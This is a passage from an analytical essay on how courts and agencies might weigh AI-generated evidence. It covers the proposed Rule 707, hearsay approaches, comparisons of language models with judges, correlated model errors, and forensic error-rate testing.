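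A determined judge therefore has several ways to keep out the chatbot's answer, but none is certain to work. A defendant with a less determined judge would have trouble winning on appeal. Owens argues that judges are already making these rulings inconsistently at trial, usually without written opinions, so the lack of appellate cases doesn't show that existing rules work. That is a fair point, but the lack of written opinions also makes her own claim hard to check. Written testimony in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued the opposite, that lawyers are unlikely to offer such evidence because doing so would be risky. This is plausible for a chatbot's answer that names a burglar, but less so for a polished chart of a drug ring, which doesn't look absurd.

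### Objections about breadth and cost

The American Association for Justice worried about evidence that nobody currently disputes, such as security camera footage, phone location data and trucks' electronic logs of driving time. A nurse who testified that she checked a patient's chart for allergies might face questions about the reliability of the hospital's records software. The association expected many side disputes over such evidence, which different judges would resolve differently.

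Capra replied that the rule covered only output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it. He thought the draft could have said "evidence" instead of "machine-generated evidence" to the same effect. His reply is convincing for the nurse and the security camera, since neither involves anything like an expert's opinion. But dozens of lawyers read the draft differently, which suggests that judges might have too. The redraft's switch to "artificial intelligence" should help.

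The association also suggested exempting instruments that people routinely use to produce the kind of output in question. That exemption would work well for truck logs but badly for language models. If detectives asked chatbots about every burglary, the practice would become routine without the answers getting any better. The association's argument for starting small is stronger, because the committee could easily strengthen a narrow rule later but would find it hard to repeal a broad one.

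Some of the Justice Department's practical objections are harder to dismiss:

- **A second expert.** A doctor can interpret a fetal heart monitor strip but usually can't explain how the monitor works. The department feared that parties would have to hire another expert to vouch for the machine. Both drafts apply only when no expert testifies, so this risk seems small.
- **Rulings on tools.** A ruling that a tool is unreliable could follow a crime lab into every later case, while a ruling in its favor would not stop the next defendant from challenging the same tool. This is a real burden for the lab. But if the tool has a flaw that affects many cases, later defendants should be able to use the earlier ruling.
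- **Deadlines.** A party might learn of a challenge only after the deadline for naming experts, when it could no longer add one. Capra wrote the redraft's notice provision partly in response, and judges can adjust their schedules to go with it.
- **Mixed work.** A person may review and approve something that AI drafted, such as the minutes of a meeting. The department said it would often be impossible to separate the machine's contribution afterward. The redraft doesn't explain how a judge should treat such a document.

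The department also complained that the published draft did not specify whether a party must disclose earlier versions of its prompt, and the redraft omits this too. This gap matters more than most of the others because a party can reword its prompt repeatedly and file only the result it prefers, just as it can by running the same prompt many times.

### Would the rule let in more weak evidence?

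Several opponents thought Rule 707 would make things worse by giving parties an approved way to do without experts. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, disagreeing with the federal defenders, said the rule "incentivizes the removal of experts." According to Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules records, LCJ similarly argued that the draft's text was too permissive and that a committee note could not fix that.

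Roth replied that parties can already do without an expert, so the rule would only add a requirement. The May 2026 redraft went further by moving the expectation of an expert from the note into the text. Capra hopes that nobody will ever use the rule. He compared it to a road sign that says "Go Back," since a party that must find an expert to get its output admitted might as well have the expert testify. His point also answers the Justice Department's complaint that Rule 707 would almost never apply, because a rule can be useful by changing what lawyers do before trial.

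The redraft doesn't resolve a different objection from the Washington Legal Foundation, which argues that "more likely than not" is too low a standard when nobody can cross-examine the source. Under that standard, it says, a judge could admit AI output on "60 percent confidence that the output will be 100 percent accurate." The foundation would instead require clear and convincing evidence, preferably from an expert.

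The quoted phrase mixes up two quantities. The judge decides how likely it is that the method is reliable, and even a reliable method is sometimes wrong. Suppose that a reliable method gives the right answer 95 percent of the time and an unreliable one 50 percent of the time. If the judge is 60 percent sure that the method is reliable, the chance that its answer is right is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

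If the foundation's standard required her to be 80 percent sure, the chance would rise to 86 percent. If courts called a method reliable when it was right only 80 percent of the time, the original 77 percent would fall to 68 percent. The burden of proof and the definition of "reliable" matter about equally in this example, and raising the burden alone would not settle the definition.

The foundation is right that cross-examination is part of the case for Rule 702's modest threshold. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court relied on it to expose weak testimony that the judge admits. But a higher standard that applied only when no expert testified would create the double test that Capra objected to. Requiring an expert at trial, as his Version Three would have done, would address the foundation's concern without a second standard. LCJ asked the committee to consider at its October symposium whether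 a party can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without a sponsoring expert to cross-examine.

### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees with the Justice Department that existing rules can handle most AI evidence. His article *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution* is forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, and Solum (2026) published its abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Bellin thinks the rules work when an expert relies on AI, because she must show that her tools are reliable, and when somebody uses AI to forge evidence. Unlike the Department, he sees a gap when a witness who isn't an expert testifies about what an AI system "told" her. In his example, no existing rule clearly forbids a crime victim or a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

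Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made out of court that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges exclude it unless an exception applies. If a detective testified that an informant had named the defendant, the judge would normally sustain a hearsay objection. Under federal law, only a person can make a hearsay statement, so the rule would not apply if the detective instead repeated a chatbot's answer naming the defendant. Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* describes a similar result in California, where the hearsay statute requires a human speaker. Bellin would extend the definition to include statements by AI.

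The hearsay approach has a practical advantage over Rule 707. Trial lawyers make hearsay objections all the time, and a judge doesn't need to understand a language model to see that the detective is repeating what it produced. The output would also be excluded by default, whereas the redraft of Rule 707 applies only if the judge first decides that the output resembles expert testimony.

But the hearsay proposal would also be open to the objections about breadth. It would still require a definition of AI, and it would cover every factual assertion by an AI system, including an automatic transcript or the translation of a text message. At least some of these would fall outside Rule 707.

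#### What the exceptions would admit

Bellin stresses that his change would not make all AI statements inadmissible. He calls the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to separating good AI evidence from bad. But many hearsay exceptions depend on human psychology. The Haub Advocacy Blog gives the example of excited utterances, which courts admit because a startled person has little time to invent a story, but an AI system doesn't get startled. Dying declarations raise the same problem.

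This is less damaging than it sounds, because a statement that fits no exception is excluded. The exceptions that matter for AI depend on circumstances other than a speaker's state of mind. Three parts of the federal hearsay rules seem most relevant.

A party can use an opponent's own statements as evidence against that opponent. If a company's chatbot promised a customer a refund, the customer could offer the promise as evidence against the company, provided the court treated it as a statement the company had authorized.

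The exception for business records, which covers records that an organization makes and keeps as a regular practice, could admit too much. Suppose a lender uses a language model to value every house it lends against and files the results. The lender could argue that each valuation is a business record. The borrower would then have to show that the method was untrustworthy, whereas under Rule 707 the lender would have to prove that the method was reliable. The exception requires the information to come from "someone with knowledge," and courts could limit the problem by holding that a model does not qualify, but then the exception would admit very few AI conclusions.

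The residual exception to the hearsay rule is for trustworthy statements that no other exception covers. A party relying on it must give notice, show sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and show that the statement is more probative than other evidence it could reasonably obtain. A party with good validation studies could meet the trustworthiness requirement, and the requirement about other evidence would often lead it to call an expert. The residual exception could work much like the redraft of Rule 707, although with less guidance on what to test.

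The detective's testimony would fail all three. The defendant did not make or authorize the statement, the detective obtained it to investigate a crime, and nothing shows that the chatbot is good at identifying burglars. He could perhaps mention the answer to explain why he searched the defendant's garage, because the prosecutor would not be offering it as true in that case. Judges would have to watch for abuse of that option, as they already do with informants' tips.

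*Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* (internetcases) describes *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, in which an insurer offered a wind report from a system that combined storm models, AI, radar data and real-world observations. The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay. Under Bellin's definition, the policyholder could raise that objection even if no human had written any of the report. The result might then depend on whether the system produced such reports for every storm or only for disputed claims, which isn't a very good guide to whether it measures wind correctly.

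#### The argument about cross-examination

Capra's memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rejects the hearsay route in one sentence, because nobody can cross-examine a machine. The hearsay rule encourages a party to bring the speaker to court, where the other side can question him under oath. A chatbot can't take an oath, so excluding its statement won't produce a better version of the same evidence.

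This explains why the current rule leaves machines out, but it doesn't show that the rule couldn't include them. Courts exclude many statements by people who have since died, and nobody can cross-examine those people either. Bellin's argument depends only on the jury having no good way to test what the detective repeats.

Roth's work suggests a more serious problem. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she argues that the rules give litigants too few ways to challenge information when cross-examination can't expose its flaws. Such information includes machine output, information conveyed by animals, and hearsay statements by absent speakers. If she is right, litigants already have too few ways to challenge an absent person's statement once a hearsay exception lets it in, and they would have the same problem with AI statements. In the earlier *Machine Testimony*, she called courts'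 efforts to fit machines into existing categories, including hearsay, "intellectually incoherent."

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by treating AI statements as hearsay and adding an exception for those that meet the requirements of Rule 702. The detective's testimony would then be inadmissible by default, and a party with a well-tested system would know what it had to prove. To prevent the problem with the lender's valuations, the new exception would have to replace the business records exception for AI conclusions.

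### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court applies this right to "testimonial" statements, roughly those made mainly to provide evidence for a prosecution. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court held that prosecutors can't introduce an absent analyst's testimonial findings through another expert who took no part in the work. A chatbot's answer to a detective has a similar purpose, so a defendant might argue that the chatbot should be treated as an absent analyst.

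Courts have generally not applied the constitutional right to confront witnesses to machine output, because they don't regard a machine as a witness. John Siffert, a member of the evidence committee, and two co-authors wrote that the confrontation cases don't apply to such output because it isn't testimonial. Owens accepted that Rule 707 doesn't rest directly on the constitutional right, though she thought the rule served the same purpose. Bellin's amendment would define a chatbot's answer as hearsay, but it wouldn't make the chatbot a witness under the Constitution, because an evidence rule can't decide that question.

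The right to confront witnesses may still apply to people who contribute to the output. If an analyst chose which messages to give the model and wrote a report on the results for trial, her statements may be testimonial, and the prosecutor may have to call her. Similarly, if a neighbor told police that she saw the defendant outside the house and the detective gave her statement to the chatbot, the prosecutor should not be able to avoid calling her by using the model's paraphrase. The right protects only defendants in criminal cases, so it would not help a borrower who disputes a valuation or an asylum applicant who disputes a summary.

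## The view that AI should be judged against the human it would replace

Rule 707, the existing evidence rules and Bellin's hearsay proposal all concern whether an AI assessment is good enough for a court to consider. Some scholars think it is more useful to ask whether the assessment is better than what a person would have produced. *In re Weber* shows the appeal of this view, because the human expert's mistakes introduced more error into his figures than the small differences between Copilot's answers would have.

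Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai (2022) apply this view to government agencies in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*. For them, the question is "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones." They argue that human decisions have the same complexity, inscrutability and bias that critics find in government algorithms. Nobody can inspect an official's brain. Officials get tired, forget things and have racial prejudices, and groups of officials fall into groupthink.

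*Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, a short 2022 essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that the digital option is not always better. It says an agency must be able to specify its goal precisely, have relevant and current data, and check that the system improves on the status quo. The essay predates ChatGPT and is mainly about systems that make predictions from large datasets. A language model can produce an answer even when an agency meets none of those conditions.

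Existing decision processes can be highly error-prone. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that the Labor Department's workers' compensation system gets 20 to 40 percent of cases wrong, and that 44 percent of food stamp denials are incorrect. An AI system that was wrong 15 percent of the time might be a large improvement, even though that error rate would sound unacceptable. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) argues that people often prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them.

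The comparison suits agencies better than courts. An agency has to decide every claim, so if it rejects the model, an official decides. A judge who excludes a lender's AI valuation can leave the lender to hire an appraiser. The fair comparison is then between the AI valuation and the appraiser's work, and the money the lender saves by using AI doesn't help the borrower.

### A war-crimes appeal

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have compared language models with federal judges in two experiments. In the first, *Judge AI* (2026), they gave GPT-4o an appeal that the scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 federal judges.

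The case closely follows a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help toward those crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

- **Precedent.** Some judges received an earlier decision that required no such proof, which favored upholding the conviction. The others received one that did require it, which favored reversal.
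- **Sympathy.** The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant. It upheld the conviction significantly more often when precedent favored doing so, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges showed the reverse pattern. When precedent favored upholding the conviction, all the judges given the unsympathetic defendant upheld it, but only about 40 percent of those given the sympathetic one did. GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs with the unsympathetic defendant and in all 25 with the sympathetic one.

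Three of the judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their own ruling, which GPT-4o never did. The judges had less than an hour and a great deal to read, so this probably exaggerates how often judges make this mistake in real cases.

It is harder to say who decided better, because no version of the case had a single correct result. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it. The experiment shows what influenced the decisions but doesn't measure their accuracy. Still, few people would defend letting a defendant's likability decide a question about the elements of a crime.

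Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models and settings, and some of the newer models did respond to sympathy. They suggest that GPT-4o did not because it could not take in the longest documents and worked from summaries, which may have removed the subtle cues. But they report that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the difference may lie in the models themselves. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout both received the full documents, and only Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect.

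### Which state's law applies

The second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), uses a more ordinary case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court sets her damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law would cap those damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law would not. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

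Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota's looser standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the location of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic, and they decided the correct answer to each in advance.

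GPT-5 reached that answer in all 200 of its runs. The judges reached it 52 percent of the time, and sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges' results varied a lot by version:

| Court | Accident | Both friends lived in | Answer counted as correct | Judges who reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 |
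| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 |

Of the 29 answers counted as wrong, 26 came from the South Dakota versions, but Posner and Saran doubt that there is only one correct answer here under South Dakota law. Under that state's standard, the places where the injury and the careless driving happened also count, so a judge who chose the law of the state where the accident happened may have been using the discretion the standard allows.

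In 14 of the 26 opinions, though, the judge made a clear mistake by treating the friends as living in different states because the driver had moved after the accident. The legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. If only those 14 opinions and the three Wyoming departures count as errors, the judges' error rate falls from 48 percent to about 28 percent. GPT-5 still does better, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline result.

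Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50 percent, slightly below the judges. Whether AI does better than judges therefore depends on the model, and a court would need to know which one a party had used.

### When a departure from the law is a mistake

The judges may also have disliked the Kansas damages cap, which would have cut a badly injured woman's award by two-thirds. Kansas law was the designated answer for 46 percent of the judges, but only 31 percent chose it. The sample is too small to establish that the cap was the reason. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, shortly after the judges took part, so a judge who resisted it in the experiment departed from the law at the time but anticipated the change.

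Posner and Saran draw on legal realism, which holds that judges respond to policy and morality as well as formal rules, and that this can be good. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a judge who bends a rule may prevent an absurd result and keep the public's confidence in the courts. Judges also have different philosophies, so the legal system doesn't depend on a single way of thinking.

They find a further clue in the war-crimes experiment, which Spamann and Klöhn had also given to law students. The students mostly followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as GPT-4o did. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a 2026 lecture, as reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

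This isn't a strong argument, because students might apply precedent better than judges do even though there are many reasons not to appoint them as judges, including their inexperience with witnesses. Realism also justifies some departures better than others. A judge who openly says that a cap is unjust gives the losing side something to appeal, but none of the judges in the war-crimes case mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

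The comparative argument is strongest when the law sets one measurable goal. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only flight risk. A machine-learning model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and the researchers estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. However, the model was not a language model, and few legal questions are so narrow. For example, there is no similar measure of whether a summary of an asylum claim is fair.

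In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments using short written cases in which legal rules and justice conflict. They collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the two considerations. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide based on justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Some prompts made the models somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

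This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the prompt. If an agency tells its officials to apply the regulations, many will still make allowances for an unusual case. A model given the same instruction may make almost none, and the agency will then have changed its policy without announcing it.

Katz has proposed evaluating AI on such questions by its accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*. Persuasiveness seems out of place in a test of reliability, because a model can write a convincing defense of a bad decision.

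### Consistent answers can be wrong

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. This is usually an advantage, since two people with the same claim should get the same result, but it is easy to mistake consistency for accuracy.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced defendants in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did and were closer to the judges' average. Nobody knows the correct sentence, but the study concludes that the models' sentences must be closer than the judges' to any plausible correct sentence.

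That doesn't follow. Suppose the judges' sentences average 8 years with a standard deviation of 3 years, and a model always gives 10 years. The model is 2 years from the judges' average, so it does better than a typical judge on the study's measure. Now suppose the correct sentence is 6 years. A common way to score errors is the mean squared error, which combines how much the sentences vary with how far their average is from the correct one:

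mean squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average − correct sentence)²

Judges: 3² + (8 − 6)² = 13

Model: 0² + (10 − 6)² = 16

The judges do better, even though they disagree with one another and the model never varies. The study's reasoning would hold on this measure if the model's average matched the judges' average exactly. It can fail when the model's sentences are consistently too harsh or consistently too lenient.

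NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that models acting as jurors in sexual assault cases were more consistent than people and less willing to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

In the choice-of-law experiment, GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state in every run, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. Its 50 percent score was close to the judges' 52 percent, but a Wyoming litigant would have had a good chance with a human judge and none with GPT-4.1.

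### Written hypotheticals and real files

In both of their experiments, Posner and Saran gave the model agreed or established facts, arguments from both sides and the relevant legal sources. In a real asylum claim, the file might contain a bad translation and two statements that give different dates for the same event, and it might lack the most important document. An official has to notice what is missing and decide whom to believe. A model that applies the law perfectly to agreed facts may not be good at this.

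The judges worked under artificial conditions too. They had 50 minutes for the choice-of-law case and no clerks or colleagues to consult. The experiments left out some of the hardest parts of judging and some of the help judges normally have, and it isn't obvious whether the judges or the AI benefited more.

Real cases are hard to use as tests because they seldom come with a known correct answer, and a model may have seen the published decision in training. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked four models to predict every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects surprisingly well, but conventional metrics overstated their performance. Predicting a court's decision is also different from deciding correctly, because a perfect forecaster would predict the court's mistakes too.

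The newest models in these comparisons with judges date from 2025, and no published comparison seems to have used a 2026 release. Current models would probably do at least as well on the choice-of-law case, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro already had perfect scores, so rerunning it would reveal little about how much models have improved since then. In August 2026, Lawfare published trials of newer models on court tasks such as preparing for oral argument. These trials are useful, but they don't show how well the models decide cases. A more informative test would give judges and current models the same incomplete files and score both against answers that independent experts had agreed on beforehand.

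### When one model decides every case

Even a fair test can mislead if it reports only an average. Suppose an agency has 10,000 benefit claims that it should approve, including 500 from people who work for cash and have no payslips. Human officials wrongly refuse 12 percent of the claims in each group. A language model does better on the other claims, but it usually treats missing payslips as a sign that the claimant is lying.

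| | Refused by officials | Refused by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 ordinary claims | 1,140 (12%) | 475 (5%) |
| 500 claims from cash workers | 60 (12%) | 450 (90%) |
| All 10,000 claims | 1,200 (12%) | 925 (9.25%) |

The model makes 275 fewer mistakes, but cash workers now have almost no chance of getting their benefits.

Appeals make the difference larger. If everyone wrongly refused appeals to a second official, who independently makes the same share of mistakes, 144 of the 1,200 refusals (12 percent) stand. If the agency sends appeals back to the same model and it repeats its mistakes, all 925 stand. Real officials share training and office habits, so their errors aren't fully independent, but they are unlikely to be as uniform as the model's.

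A second opinion from a different model might not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this probably reflects tempting wrong options that would fool people too. The more worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An agency that chose two excellent models might therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expected.

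The best real-world evidence comes from hiring, where many employers use the same software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, which is more than chance would predict, but in earlier data on 108 large companies, repeated rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The vendor's algorithms were not language models and scored applicants on online games, so the result shows that the problem can occur in practice but not how large it would be for legal decisions.

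*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated hiring by ten language models, each tested before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants on skills and experience, but the share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. Some of that increase may be justified, since better judges of merit should agree more often about weak applicants. But the share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups with the same qualifications, mainly because of age bias.

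One advantage of shared errors is that an agency can correct them together. Once somebody notices the problem with cash workers, the agency can change the prompt and reconsider all 500 claims. Finding 60 mistakes scattered among dozens of officials would be much harder. But somebody has to notice the problem first. *Spectrum AI* recounts how an automated system in Michigan falsely accused thousands of people receiving unemployment benefits.

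The agency could also use the model for first decisions and have officials hear the appeals. If refused claimants appealed and officials judged each appeal independently of the model, 12 percent of the model's 925 wrong refusals would stand, or 111, fewer than the 144 under the all-human system. Even then, 54 of the 111 would involve cash workers, compared with about 7 when humans made both decisions.

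## The view that systems should be tested before use, and what an error rate requires

In the example of the cash workers, the agency knew how often its model and its officials were wrong. Real agencies seldom know either error rate, and a judge who first sees an AI assessment during a lawsuit has little time to find out. Some scientists and legal scholars therefore want a method's accuracy measured before anyone relies on it. Lawyers could then argue about whether the measurements apply to the case, instead of arguing about the method from scratch in every trial.

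The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued in 2016 that forensic methods for deciding whether two samples, such as fingerprints, come from the same source must be tested on samples with known answers. It concluded that "neither experience, nor judgment, nor good professional practices" can replace such tests. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. He assumed that every mistake had been discovered. A company that defends its valuation software by citing four complaints in 50,000 valuations makes the same assumption, even though most borrowers cannot discover that a valuation was wrong.

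### Whether a method works, and whether it worked here

Under PCAST's definition, a method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. Reproducible means that different examiners get the same result. Validity as applied means that the examiner used the method properly in the case at hand. PCAST matched the two kinds of validity to Rule 702's requirements of reliable methods and reliable application.

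DNA analysis shows why a court needs both. Two people are extremely unlikely to share a full DNA profile, but a lab can mix up its samples. PCAST notes that such failures may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. Similarly, a language model that reads medical files accurately will give a wrong answer if a clerk uploads another patient's file.

If a method's steps are precisely defined and leave little to judgment, scientists can validate it by checking each step. If it depends on an examiner's judgment, they have to test it as a black box, by giving many examiners realistic problems with known answers and counting the mistakes. A language model is automated, but it has no defined steps for interpreting a contract, so it needs the kind of test that PCAST prescribed for human judgment.

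### A process instead of a witness

*Beyond the Witness* (2019), by Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of trials. It argues that evidence law still centers on witnesses even though much modern evidence comes from standardized processes. If a craftsman built a defective chair, a lawyer would question him, but if a factory built it, the design and quality checks matter more than a line worker's memory. Cross-examination is a poor way to investigate a process, so Cheng and Nunn would give the other side "enhanced discovery," meaning access to the process and a chance to test it. The jury would then consider how well the process had done in tests, how open it was to outside criticism, and whether it followed objective standards.

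Cheng and Nunn give the example of a professional perfume tester who is asked whether two fragrances are the same and smells both without knowing which is which. Nobody can observe how he reaches his verdict, but Cheng and Nunn would accept it as the output of a process if somebody had already scored him on samples with known answers. Without that record, he would be an ordinary witness giving an opinion.

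Using a language model can be either a repeatable process or a one-off judgment. An agency that runs the same model with the same prompt on every claim has a process, and it can measure how often that process fails. A lawyer who chats with the model for an hour, adding facts and rephrasing until a useful answer appears, is making the kind of one-off judgment that Cheng and Nunn would leave to the rules for witnesses. Earlier testing could not have measured how often a conversation like that ends in the right answer.

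Garrett and Rudin (2024), a law professor and a computer scientist at Duke, want a legal right to interpretable forensic AI in addition to testing. Judges have often let the workings of AI systems stay secret, partly because they believed opaque systems were more accurate. Garrett and Rudin dispute this, citing research in which "glass box" AI, which people can fully interpret, did better than opaque AI. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* summarizes their case. *From understanding to justifying* (2024) defends opaque systems, arguing that deep-learning models already work very well in fields such as biometrics and that researchers can validate them.

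They may both be right, but about different tasks. A short table of points may predict rearrest from a defendant's age and criminal record as well as anything more complicated, and the defendant can check the addition. But a table of points can't extract the facts from a 300-page asylum file. An agency could use a language model for that and an interpretable formula to combine the facts. Only the extraction would then be opaque, and somebody could check its results against the file.

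### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

The best-known black-box study in forensic science, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), tested 169 fingerprint examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Each pair combined a latent print, the often smudged kind left at crime scenes, with a print from a known finger. The prints matched in 520 pairs and came from different fingers in 224. To make the mismatched pairs difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints. The examiners did not know the answers, and they could declare a match, rule one out, call the comparison inconclusive or reject the latent print as unusable.

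Fingerprint examiners in one study declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of mismatched prints, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. PCAST recalculated the rate without the 455 inconclusive comparisons and got 6 in 3,628, or 0.17 percent. A defendant faces a definite conclusion, so the court needs to know how often definite conclusions are wrong. In PCAST's extreme example, a method that gives 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests is wrong in only 1 percent of the tests, even though every conclusion it reaches is wrong. Likewise, if a language model declines to answer on difficult files, its error rate should be calculated only from the files it answers.

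False negatives were far more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of the matching pairs, and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once. Ulery and colleagues note that the culture among examiners treats a false match as the more serious error. A prompt can shift a language model's errors in the same way, for example by telling it to refuse a claim when in doubt. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough, because it does not separate the two kinds of error.

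PCAST found only one other properly designed study, by the Miami-Dade police, and its results were much worse:

| Study | False matches | Definite conclusions on mismatched pairs | Rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | 6 | 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| Miami-Dade | 42 | 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Miami-Dade without apparent clerical errors | 7 | 960 | 0.7% | 1.4% (1 in 73) |

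PCAST would not use the last row, because researchers should not change the rules after seeing the results. This seems right for courts too, since an examiner who names an innocent person through a clerical error does that person just as much harm.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin et al., 2025) repeated the exercise with 156 examiners and lookalikes from the FBI's newer and larger database. False matches made up 0.2 percent of responses to mismatched pairs, and false exclusions made up 4.2 percent of responses to matching pairs. If only definite conclusions are counted, as PCAST recommends, the rates are roughly 0.3 and 6.3 percent. The larger database did not lead to more false matches, despite fears that it would, but one examiner made most of the false matches in the study. The average error rate would have been a poor guide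 for a defendant whose prints went to that examiner. An agency that uses one version of a language model for every claim is effectively relying on a single examiner, so it needs error rates measured for that version.

These rates may also be too low. The examiners knew they were being tested, and PCAST warned that they might make more mistakes in real casework. *Shining a Light on Black Box Studies*, from CSAFE, a statistics center that specializes in forensic evidence, argues that such studies probably underestimate error because of flaws in their design and statistics. One concern is missing answers, the subject of *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*. If examiners skip the hardest comparisons, their measured error rate will be too low.

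### What a clean record proves

A method that has made no mistakes in testing still has an unknown error rate. Suppose its true rate is *p* and the tests are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* tests without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. The conventional upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

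If a method makes no errors in n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 26 percent after 10 error-free tests (where the shortcut is slightly off), 3 percent after 100, and about 1 percent after 300. PCAST would tell a jury that a method with no errors in 100 tests could be wrong as often as 1 time in 33. It also thought that a false positive rate should certainly be below 5 percent, which takes at least 59 error-free tests to show. A single error in 300 tests raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

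The formula works only if the tests are independent, which is easy to forget with language models because rerunning one takes so little effort. In Posner and Saran's choice-of-law experiment, GPT-5 gave the designated answer in all 200 of its runs, which covered eight versions of one case. The runs are good evidence that GPT-5 handles those eight versions consistently, but they don't support the 1.5 percent bound that 200 different legal problems could. Eight independent tests without an error would give a bound of about 31 percent, and even that is too low here because the eight versions share most of their facts.

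A low false positive rate can also mislead when what a system is meant to detect is rare. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, with a model that catches 95 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest claims. It flags 95 fraudulent claims and 99 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged claims are honest. An official deciding whether to stop someone's payments needs to know how common fraud is as well as how accurate the model is.

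### Testing a language model

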